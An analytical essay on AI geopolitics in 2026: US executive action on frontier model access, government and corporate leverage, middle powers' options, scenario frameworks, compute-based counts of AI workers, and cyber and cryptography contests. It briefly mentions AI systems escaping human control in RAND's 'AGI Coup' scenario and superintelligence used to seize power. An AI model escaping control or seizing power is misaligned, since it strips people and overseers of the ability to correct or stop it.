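On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, security agencies will develop a classified test of how good models are at cyber operations. Developers can volunteer a model for testing. If it scores above a threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that Trump couldn't have created one without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

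The restrictions that followed looked much less voluntary. Within two weeks the government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called chaotic. Anthropic got the ban lifted at the end of June after weeks of negotiation. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

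In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House would decide which companies got access to new frontier models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report, also quotes a White House official who denied this and said that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The two companies' actions in June are better evidence than either account. OpenAI limited a major release because the government asked it to, whether or not it had a legal right to refuse. A company has many reasons to comply with such a request, including the hope of federal contracts and the fear of being treated like Anthropic.

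The administration finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally planning to build its public services on American AI would want the second question answered before starting.

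An export rule reaches further than a domestic licence because it can apply to American chips and models in other countries, but foreign customers can switch to sellers it doesn't cover. Chen and Soni reported that demand for a Chinese open-weight model rose during the June restrictions. In July, the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

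### Emergency powers, ownership and a national project

In a crisis, a government can take what it needs from a company without buying it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president order firms to put government contracts ahead of their other work. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Using it to claim a large share of a company's compute would be a much bigger step, though it would fit the law's purpose fairly well. It is less clear that a president could use it to make a company retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks.

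Government part-ownership of AI companies has support from people who agree on little else. In summer 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI supply chain, from developers to chipmakers, and pay the proceeds to Americans each year (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). Trump spoke in favour of a partnership with the AI companies in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5% stake for American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The federal government already holds stakes in 40 companies, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these as bids for control rather than rescues.

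A government can hold a stake in a company's profits without controlling its AI. A 5% holding would give the government income and perhaps some information, but other shareholders could outvote it. A 50% holding with full voting rights could let the government block or replace directors. Either holding would also give the government a financial reason to let the company grow, which might make it a more lenient regulator.

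In the most extreme case, a government would run AI development as a national project. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, imagine the US government nationalising AI research, data centres and talent, on the model of the Manhattan Project. They warn that other governments might then start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. A US takeover could thus leave fewer independent developers in the country while prompting more state projects abroad.

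The comparison with the Manhattan Project is limited because there was no atomic bomb industry to take over in 1942, whereas AI companies already have customers around the world and staff who could resign. A government that mainly wanted to decide who gets the best models might find it much easier to use export rules and private pressure, as Washington did in June, than to take over the companies.

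### How a firm can press a government

An AI company's simplest power is to withhold its product. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that alarmed officials in Washington. Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model first to find flaws in their own software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. For a while, two companies made decisions about national cyber-defence that a government would normally make. By July the White House had launched its own clearinghouse for software flaws, and one of CNBC's sources expected it to take over choosing the partner organisations.

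Withholding works better against weaker states. Segal suggests that companies could cut them off from models, data or compute in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. The United States can usually turn to another supplier. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, notes that OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft have all pursued defence contracts. A plateau would make any one supplier easier to replace, since several companies would have equally good models. To put much pressure on a large state, they would have to refuse together, and each would be tempted to take the business the others had turned down.

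Companies can also build their next data centre in a country with lower taxes or looser rules, though they can't easily move a finished one. This is a real threat to a middle power that badly wants the investment. It is weaker against the US government, because export rules also apply to American chips in foreign data centres, as Moonshot found in Indonesia. Building abroad also gives some leverage to the host government, which could cut off the data centre's electricity.

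Technical standards are a slower form of pressure. Segal thinks firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government rules, helped by understanding their models better than regulators do. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Anthropic was already giving Mythos to selected partners before the June order set up early access for trusted partners. Officials may not have copied the idea, but they were regulating a practice that a company had established. Governments can regain some of this influence by developing their own tests. The American test is classified, which makes it harder for companies to train models to pass it.

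### Could a corporation be an independent pole?

Some writers already describe technology companies as something like states. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who says they "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. But to count as a separate power in a multipolar world, a company would have to be able to pursue its own policy even when a major government, including its home government, was determined to stop it.

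That ability depends on five conditions. The company would have to survive refusing to work for its own government, and be able to sell to foreign customers without permission. Its models would have to keep running if a government closed some of its data centres, so it would need chips, power and replacement parts in places that no single government could reach. It would also need protection against the arrest of its staff and the seizure of its property. Finally, it would have to offer something that governments couldn't get from a competitor.

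Anthropic met the first of these conditions in 2026, at least for a time. It refused the Pentagon's terms and went on to release leading models. But it relied on American judges to block the wider bans, so part of its protection came from the state it was resisting. It failed the second condition in June, when it had to negotiate for weeks to restore foreigners' access to its product. No AI company comes close to meeting the third and fourth. A company could ask another country for protection, but it would then depend on that country instead.

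The last condition gets harder to meet if AI stops near human level. Segal fears that a laboratory with superintelligence could seize power by launching cyberattacks or inventing new weapons, which would make the other conditions largely irrelevant. A company whose AI was only as good as its competitors' couldn't count on that advantage.

A corporation is therefore unlikely to become an independent pole while its home state is strong and united. It could more plausibly become one if the state came to depend on it. If a government's tax office, hospitals and army all ran on one company's AI, enforcing a law against that company might bring the government's own administration to a halt. Governments can guard against this by using several suppliers and keeping copies of the models they rely on. A company could also more easily resist a badly divided government, or a small state whose economy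 produced far less than the company's AI workforce.

The number of powers depends on the kind of contest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are three competitors when a hospital chooses an AI system, but they would probably count as one power in a confrontation with China, because the US government could direct or restrict all three without owning them.

### The choices of middle powers

Most states have neither a frontier developer nor much compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin School, 2025) describes these states as choosing between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese AI gives the supplier ways to harm it, such as stealing its data or withholding the best models. A state that limits its use of foreign AI avoids this but falls behind economically and militarily. Seven months after the paper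 came out, the US government demonstrated the danger of dependency by cutting foreigners off from Fable 5.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways for middle powers to gain more control while accepting some dependence as unavoidable. They can align with the United States or China, specialise in one part of the supply chain, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places.

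**Joining a bloc** is the quickest way for a country to get the best models, and an ally may receive better terms than other customers. Those terms aren't guaranteed as long as the supplying country's government can change the rules at will.

**Specialising** gives a state something to bargain with. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, Europe could use ASML and the size of its market to negotiate for access to AI and compute. Negele and colleagues doubt that it could do so freely, because of geopolitical sensitivities and because its partners may not want to spread more powerful AI. Refusing to sell new machines would also take years to have an effect, because it would reduce future chip production but leave existing data centres running.

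**Pooling resources** is the most ambitious option. Abecassis and colleagues think that a group of mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", could build frontier models together, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Members would combine their data centres, share the cost of the first and most expensive stage of training, and contribute specialised data. The project would look for research directions that don't depend on matching American spending, and would sell reliable AI to industries that need to trust it. Abecassis and colleagues also count on the project attracting talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

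Compute is the harder problem. On the mid-2025 figures, countries outside the United States and China together had only about 10% of the world's total, less than a seventh of the American share. But the project would be competing with individual American companies, each of which has only part of that share. Abecassis and colleagues think the bridge powers' existing and planned compute is probably enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, though they concede that keeping up afterwards would probably take far more investment.

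Negele and colleagues give reasons to doubt that Europe could organise such a project quickly. Europe attracts only 6% of the venture capital that goes into AI, pays much more than the United States for energy, and loses many of its best researchers to American companies. The EU decides slowly because it relies on consensus, and its member states still control defence and intelligence. In their report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues ask the President of the European Commission to commission a plan within months, rather than choosing a strategy themselves. The plan would be led by somebody with the authority Mario Draghi brought to his report on European competitiveness, and would identify which capabilities Europe can buy and which it must control. The report differs from the Oxford Martin paper more in emphasis than in diagnosis, but the two are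 less independent than they appear because Maximilian Negele is an author of both.

**Relying on open-weight models** is cheaper than any joint project, and Washington hasn't blocked it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the US vetting plan exempts lower-cost open models. The state would still need foreign chips and, unless AI progress had plateaued, a developer willing to keep publishing new versions. It would also need to trust that the developer hadn't trained the model to favour a particular government.

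Segal raises the main objection to a joint project. He expects middle powers never to catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI learns to improve itself rapidly. Both parts of this argument depend on the frontier continuing to advance, so the case for a joint project would be much stronger if progress levelled off.

But middle powers wouldn't catch up just by having equally good models. If the EU and the United States had the same AI and used the same fraction of their compute to run it, the United States would have 15 AI workers for each European one, based on 2025 shares of compute. So a middle power that expects AI progress to plateau should probably spend more of its money on data centres and electricity, and less on training its own model, than one that expects progress to continue.

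The Chatham House paper on defence and AI is more optimistic. It argues that AI could become multipolar because governments are spending more on defence technology and looking for suppliers they trust. It also divides the AI race into building the best models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding uses for it. Smaller countries are better placed in the last two. If investors lost patience with expensive frontier models, money might shift towards cheaper open ones, which would help these countries further. This is plausible for commercial uses but less convincing for military ones, because whether a military system is good enough depends on what the opponent has.

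### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues' 2025 report for RAND combines many of these possibilities. It organises them by how centralised AGI development is (several actors race closely or one leads) and by the geopolitical outcome. AGI can strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or development can halt before AGI arrives.

| | United States gains | Adversaries gain | Both lose | Development halts |
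|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Several powers survive in all four scenarios in the top row, though in very different conditions. In the first, developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies then pull ahead by deploying it faster and restricting their rivals' access to chips. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China have roughly equivalent AGI, and each tries to lock other countries into its systems. AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it.

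In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap, export controls fail, and corporations, criminals and small states all get it, so governments exhaust themselves dealing with the consequences. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China both keep developing it slowly in secret.

The scenarios in the bottom row mostly lack a balance of power. In "The New '90s", American companies working closely with their government get more than a year ahead of everyone else. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI helps China's rulers watch their population and gives them more honest advice than their subordinates do, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems escape human control. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan, that could lead to war.

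"Cold War 2" most closely matches a multipolar world in which AI stays at human level. "The Wild Frontier" has more powers, but some of them build superintelligence, so AI does not stay at that level. The first scenario also has several holders of AGI, but the gap between them is widening.

The RAND team chose the eight scenarios for the size of their impact, not their probability, and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. Four of them include several powers, but this doesn't mean a multipolar outcome has a 50% chance. The two variables also affect each other, since a government's export controls can change how many actors are able to build AGI.

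The grid has no column for the multipolar scenario. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain relative to the rest of the world, but they left it out because they thought one side would usually gain more. "Cold War 2" therefore appears under "adversaries gain", even though the two sides end up about level. For a middle power, falling further behind both sides could matter more than which of them was slightly ahead. No scenario ends with a corporation as the leading power. In "The AGI Coup", companies build the AGI but then lose control of it.

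The RAND scenarios suggest when a government would take over AI development from its companies. In the first, defence keeps pace with attack, and AGI spreads through companies and universities. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the US government decides to control development directly. Events in 2026 fit this pattern on a small scale. The US government had preferred to leave AI companies alone, but it began to intervene in their releases after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into software.

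## What rivals compete on when their systems are equally able

If several powers have AI of about the same ability, ability can't explain why one of them does better than the others. Through most of the last century, countries competed over economic and political models, such as markets against central planning. One view is that once AI can do most mental work, the important thing would instead be whose AI is more capable. That may well be true while one side's AI is clearly better.

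Equally able systems could still differ in number, speed, cost, reliability, special skills and how well people use them. Some of these trade off against each other, such as number and speed. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (Liu, Yang and Li, 2026), a Chinese commentary on inference, gives the example of an H100 chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, where the reading takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.07. Operators therefore group several dozen users' requests into a batch, so that the chip writes a token for each user every time it reads the parameters. This raises total output dozens of times, but users wait longer while the batch fills up. An owner can therefore use the same chips to run many slow AI workers or fewer fast ones. A navy tracking missiles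 would want fast workers, while a tax office checking old returns would want as many as possible.

Small differences in reliability become large on long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and every step has to succeed, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of jobs. At 98% per step, it will finish only 36%. Two models with nearly the same score on a test of short tasks could therefore differ widely in how many long jobs they finish.

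Systems with equal general ability can also differ in a particular skill. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On general tests the lag was about four months.

### Counting AI workers

The size of an AI workforce depends on three quantities:

AI workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker

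Suppose that one power has 10 million chips and its rival has 2 million. Each chip writes 1,000 tokens a second in total, and each AI worker needs 50. The larger power can run 10 million × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 200 million workers and the smaller one 40 million, a ratio of 5. (All these figures are illustrative.)

Suppose the smaller power's model needs a third as many tokens to do the same work. Its chips can then do as much as 120 million of the larger power's workers, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A threefold difference is realistic. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that reasoning models write about eight times as much as ordinary ones. They also report that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many.

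But an efficiency lead is probably easier to lose than a lead in chips. The larger power can copy a better method, and if the smaller power publishes its model's weights, the larger power can run that model on its own 10 million chips.

### The same sum with published figures

Epoch AI measures chip stocks in H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do, then multiplying by the number of chips (*AI Chip Owners*). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

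Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner rather than location, estimates that Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings the Chinese total to about 1.7 million, which is fairly close to 10% of the world's stock.

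The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

Published figures for throughput are harder to find. An H100 that takes 21 milliseconds per reading can generate about 48 tokens a second for each user. Taking "several dozen" simultaneous users to mean 30, it would generate about 1,440 tokens a second in total. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so the table is based on the assumption that each holder uses half of its chips to run AI workers that each generate 50 tokens a second.

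| Holder | What the chip figure measures | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | AI workers (very rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips in the country | 14.4 million | 210 million |
| China | Chips in the country | 2 million | 29 million |
| Google | Chips it owns | 5 million | 72 million |
| OpenAI | Chips it uses | 1.7 million | 25 million |
| Google DeepMind | Chips it uses | 1.6 million | 23 million |
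| Anthropic | Chips it uses | 1.2 million | 17 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chips it uses | 1.0 million | 14 million |
| SpaceXAI | Chips it uses | 0.6 million | 9 million |

The rows overlap because Google DeepMind uses some of Google's chips and most of the companies' chips are in the United States. The country figures are the customs shares multiplied by the 20 million total, although the shares cover a slightly longer period than the total does.

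The estimated numbers of workers could easily be ten times too high. A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up about 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. The remaining 10 must hold the records of 30 conversations, which is too little space for long jobs. A human-level AI might also need a much larger model, and some jobs need faster workers. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra 2026), a test of AI chips by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares chips running coding agents at 90 and 150 tokens a second per user. Those speeds would cut the workforce by about half and two thirds, respectively.

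Liu and colleagues report that China used over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. At 50 tokens a second, that would keep 32 million AI workers running around the clock, which is close to the table's 29 million. The match is probably a coincidence, because the official count seems likely to include input as well as output. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced only 413 tokens of output.

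The ratio between the two countries is much more reliable than either total, because most of these errors affect both sides equally. On these figures, the United States could run about seven times as many AI workers as China. If Chinese models needed a third as many tokens to do the same work, the ratio would fall to 2.4.

The ratio does depend on how well each side's chips suit inference. Writing text depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so processing performance now looks like a doubtful proxy for inference compute, though the forecasting project AI 2027 called it a strong one in its *Compute Forecast*. Jason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. New chips are therefore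 better at running agents than their H100-equivalents suggest, and a country with mostly older chips would have a smaller AI workforce than the table implies.

Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about China's position. Training a frontier model means linking tens of thousands of the best chips into one machine, but copies of a finished model can run separately on smaller groups of chips. Older chips can still do work that isn't urgent, such as processing documents overnight. SemiAnalysis's results suggest that older chips won't help much with the most demanding work. Running Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, Nvidia's newer B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100, and chips of the H100's generation struggled to run agents on the much larger Kimi K3. Software also made a large difference in these tests. On Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's chips outperformed AMD's more than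 20-fold with the same open-source software, largely because engineers had tuned it better for Nvidia.

China can't easily make up the shortage with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

OpenAI alone could run nearly as many AI workers as all of China. The analyst Dylan Patel expects compute to become even more concentrated. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid everyone else for compute. If he is right, most states would have far fewer AI workers than either company, though both companies would still answer to the US government.

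No power would have enough AI workers to do everything it wanted. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. An AI worker that designs weapons can't earn money abroad at the same time, so rivals would also have to choose which contests to put their workers into.

### Military planning and autonomous weapons

A military staff can usually work out only a few plans in detail. With human-level AI it could work out thousands and test each one against a simulated enemy. If both sides did this, the advantage of having more planners would probably shrink quickly, because each side's AI would anticipate most of the other's ideas. Better information would help more than extra planners. For example, a side that knew where the enemy's fuel was could beat one that had five times as many planners but lacked that information.

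The two sides would also differ in how much they let AI decide without waiting for an officer. In air defence, a delay of a few seconds can be too long. But if the AI doesn't wait, a mistake could kill people or start a war before anyone notices. Two governments with equally able AI could reasonably make this choice differently.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that a country can have excellent AI without getting full use of it. On February 27, 2026, after the two sides disagreed about autonomous weapons and surveillance, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, one of the world's best models. American forces reportedly still used it in the strikes on Iran that began the next day. An enemy with a slightly worse model and no such dispute might have been better served. Anthropic's limits might also have prevented a disaster, but neither possibility has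 much to do with how able Claude is.

For autonomous weapons, the main constraint is likely to be factories. A drone needs a motor, a battery, an airframe and a small chip that can steer it when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were each building drones by the million, and both were adding software to guide them through the last part of an attack. Once both sides' software is good enough, the side that builds more drones has the advantage.

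That advantage could be larger than it looks. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester showed that if every weapon on each side can fire at every weapon on the other, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its weapons times the square of their number. If 2,000 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones to the finish, the larger side should win with about 1,730 left (√(2,000² − 1,000²)). To match it, the smaller side's drones would have to be four times as good. Real battles fit this law only loosely, because forces hide, retreat and rarely all fight at once, but it suggests that numbers matter a great deal when quality is equal. China's strength in batteries and industrial robots could then offset much of America's lead in AI chips.

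### Cyber attack and defence

AI helps both attackers and defenders look for flaws in software. An attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. A defender has the full source code, which the attacker often lacks, and can search it before releasing the software. If their AI is equally good, the defender might find most of the flaws first. It then has to get the fixes onto every machine that runs the software, which can take years in hospitals, power stations and other places that can't easily switch their systems off.

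Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who said they had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring about fraud and hacked accounts, but it is almost no evidence about espionage, because people usually don't know when a foreign state has stolen secrets from their government or employer.

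Cryptography is a clearer test of what happens when two rivals can make the same discovery. *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption*, a report from the news agency AFP published in Deccan Chronicle on December 3, 2026, described concern that AI's recent success in mathematics could undo some of the internet's defences. The concern came from several different results, which public discussion often confused.

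Anthropic published four papers on November 30 with results from an internal research version of Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper gives new ways for quantum computers to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to be secure against them. The attack cannot be used in practice, because it would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and no quantum computer capable of breaking encryption exists yet. The other three papers support the security of the family of methods that both standards belong to.

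A weakness in the encryption people use today is more serious. In early December the US National Security Agency urged agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Parekh (2026), also reported that government cybersecurity agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

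The New York Times then reported that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. Tangermann (2026) writes in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* that the newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI had replicated it in November.

If that account is right, Anthropic may have had the discovery to itself for at most a month or two. Replacing the encryption will take far longer. The American standards agency published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for the switch as late as 2035. The country that suffers least will probably be the one that replaces its old encryption fastest, whoever found the flaw. Even fast replacement won't protect messages that a rival has already intercepted and stored and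 later learns to decrypt.

The one important exception is when a government finds a flaw first and keeps it secret. It can then read its rivals' messages until someone else finds the flaw. A short lead in ability matters more here than in most contests, because a few weeks of access may be enough to copy an archive.

### Research

Researchers have taken up AI quickly, at least in some fields. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% of all mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. These figures exclude researchers who don't mention using AI, and they don't measure how much faster the research went.

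How much a larger AI workforce helps depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose one power can make five times as many independent attempts at a proof as its rival. If the smaller power has a 90% chance of success, the larger one has a 99.999% chance, so the extra attempts hardly matter. If the smaller power has a 50% chance, the larger one has a 97% chance. If the smaller power has only a 1% chance, the larger one has about a 4.9% chance, nearly five times as high. Extra workers therefore give the largest proportional advantage on very hard problems, as long as the attempts are independent. Since copies of one model may fail in the same ways, a rival with fewer copies in total, but of several different models, might do better.

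A computer can check an answer in mathematics, but a new drug has to go through trials. If two countries' AIs each propose 10,000 promising drugs, the number that reach patients will depend on laboratories, hospitals that recruit volunteers, and regulators. A country with half as many AI researchers could still come out ahead if it ran trials twice as fast. Materials science is similar, since someone has to make a new alloy and test whether it cracks.

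Many research results spread to rivals. If one country's AI discovers a better battery and publishes the chemistry, every country with battery factories can use it, and the one with the most factories may gain the most. Secrecy can delay the spread, but it also stops the discoverer's own companies from learning from one another. A lead in discoveries would then matter mostly in fields where the results stay secret, such as weapons and code-breaking.

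### Selling AI abroad

A foreign buyer choosing among equally able systems will consider price, whether it can keep its data in its own country, and whether the seller might cut off its access. American companies are well ahead in sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue understates the reach of Chinese AI, because a company in Brazil or Kenya that downloads an open-weight model may pay the model's developer nothing.

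Liu and colleagues think customers can switch suppliers more easily for inference than for training. A developer that changes chip supplier in the middle of a training run may lose months of work, whereas a company can send 1% of its users' requests to a new service and increase the share if the results are good. This makes it easier for a newcomer to enter the market and harder for any seller to keep customers through the quality of its model alone. Sellers therefore have a reason to tie customers in by other means, such as building the data centre, training the staff or writing the software that connects AI to a hospital's records.

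Selling AI as a service also uses up chips, and this favours the United States. A Chinese company that rented out 5 million AI workers abroad would use about a sixth of China's AI workforce in the table, while an American company would use about a fortieth of America's. Publishing weights avoids this problem because customers supply their own chips. That may be partly why so many Chinese developers do it. Demand for GLM-5.2 rose when Washington cut foreigners off from American models in June, which shows that buyers also respond to reliability of supply.

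### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, Foreign Affairs, January 2026) gives the most systematic account of how the contest changes if superintelligence doesn't arrive. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI reaches superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged", whether followers can catch up easily, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two answers, giving eight possible worlds.

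| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | The American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race that might need a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Alone at the top, and deciding how to use the lead |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Defending itself as superintelligence spreads |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others can soon copy |
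| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long race to innovate |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A commercial contest like the one over 5G |

The stakes in World Five are high, but lower than in the superintelligence worlds. Sullivan and Feldman would keep spending on research without treating it as an emergency, and would support robotics and advanced manufacturing for the long term. They warn that investors often misjudge turning points and might call AI a bubble too early or keep spending too long. They worry more here about misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military attacks than about loss of control. Washington would push American industry and the armed forces to adopt AI, and get American systems into use abroad before customers depended on Chinese ones. Even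 models behind the frontier could win a large share of the market if they were cheap and worked well with other products. Export controls would still slow China, as long as they didn't also block American sales.

In World Six, China would limit its spending on frontier models and concentrate on applications and cheap versions of American inventions. That would give the United States time to work on safety and on spreading the gains widely, through new medicines, better education and the revival of weak industries. The United States would offer partners access to models, data and infrastructure but keep the most important parts at home. It could be selective about which systems spread, since it wouldn't need to spread them as fast as possible.

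In Sullivan and Feldman's World Seven scenario, rivals race to put AI to use. Nobody could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long, so investors would hesitate to pay for one. The United States would still have to innovate as fast as China to protect its cyber, biological and military security. Sullivan and Feldman would make spreading American AI central to foreign policy, because China already sells technology abroad together with loans and large building projects. They would give more money and wider powers to the Development Finance Corporation, a US government lender, to help build data centres and networks overseas. Secrecy would achieve little, so Washington might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of important systems. Export controls would be less useful and could do harm if China could replicate the technology anyway.

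World Eight resembles the history of many earlier technologies. The United States would lead in invention, others would copy, and investment would depend on the revenue that companies expected from selling AI. The security case for public spending would be weaker because China would not be racing. Open-source models would probably dominate. Washington would aim to make American and allied systems the default in world industry before China established a cheaper alternative.

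A multipolar plateau at human level is closest to World Seven or World Eight. World Six has a clear leader, so it isn't multipolar. World Five could be multipolar, but a long plateau would probably turn it into World Seven, because followers would have years to catch up. If the best AI stopped improving, it would also matter much less whether China was racing, and Worlds Seven and Eight would become hard to tell apart.

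The weakest part of the scheme is its question about catching up, which combines models with hardware. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that models may be easy to copy even when the chips and expertise behind them aren't. As of late 2026, Chinese developers match American models within months, but Huawei makes only a few percent as much AI compute as Nvidia. The world therefore looks like World Seven in the quality of AI and more like World Five in the quantity. If an American official treated World Seven as the base case and dropped export controls, the United States would give up its largest advantage over rivals with equally able systems.

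Sullivan and Feldman write for US policymakers, so their scheme has little to offer an official in Delhi or Brussels. It matches the four contests above on one point, which is that how widely and how well countries use AI matters more in its four worlds without superintelligence than in its four worlds with it.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws on history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) to argue that spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries matters more for a country's power than leading in any one sector. General-purpose technologies are those that nearly every industry can use, such as electricity. Meacci (2025), reviewing the book in *International Affairs*, explains that Ding rejects the usual view that power goes to the country where the innovation happens.

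Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, which depended on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the late 20th century Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it did not overtake the United States, although many people had expected it to. Ding's explanation is that American companies used computers across far more of the economy.

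Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he describes a "diffusion marathon" in which countries gradually build AI into their economies over decades. He also told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. That is a separate claim, since someone could accept that diffusion decides the contest and still expect China to win.

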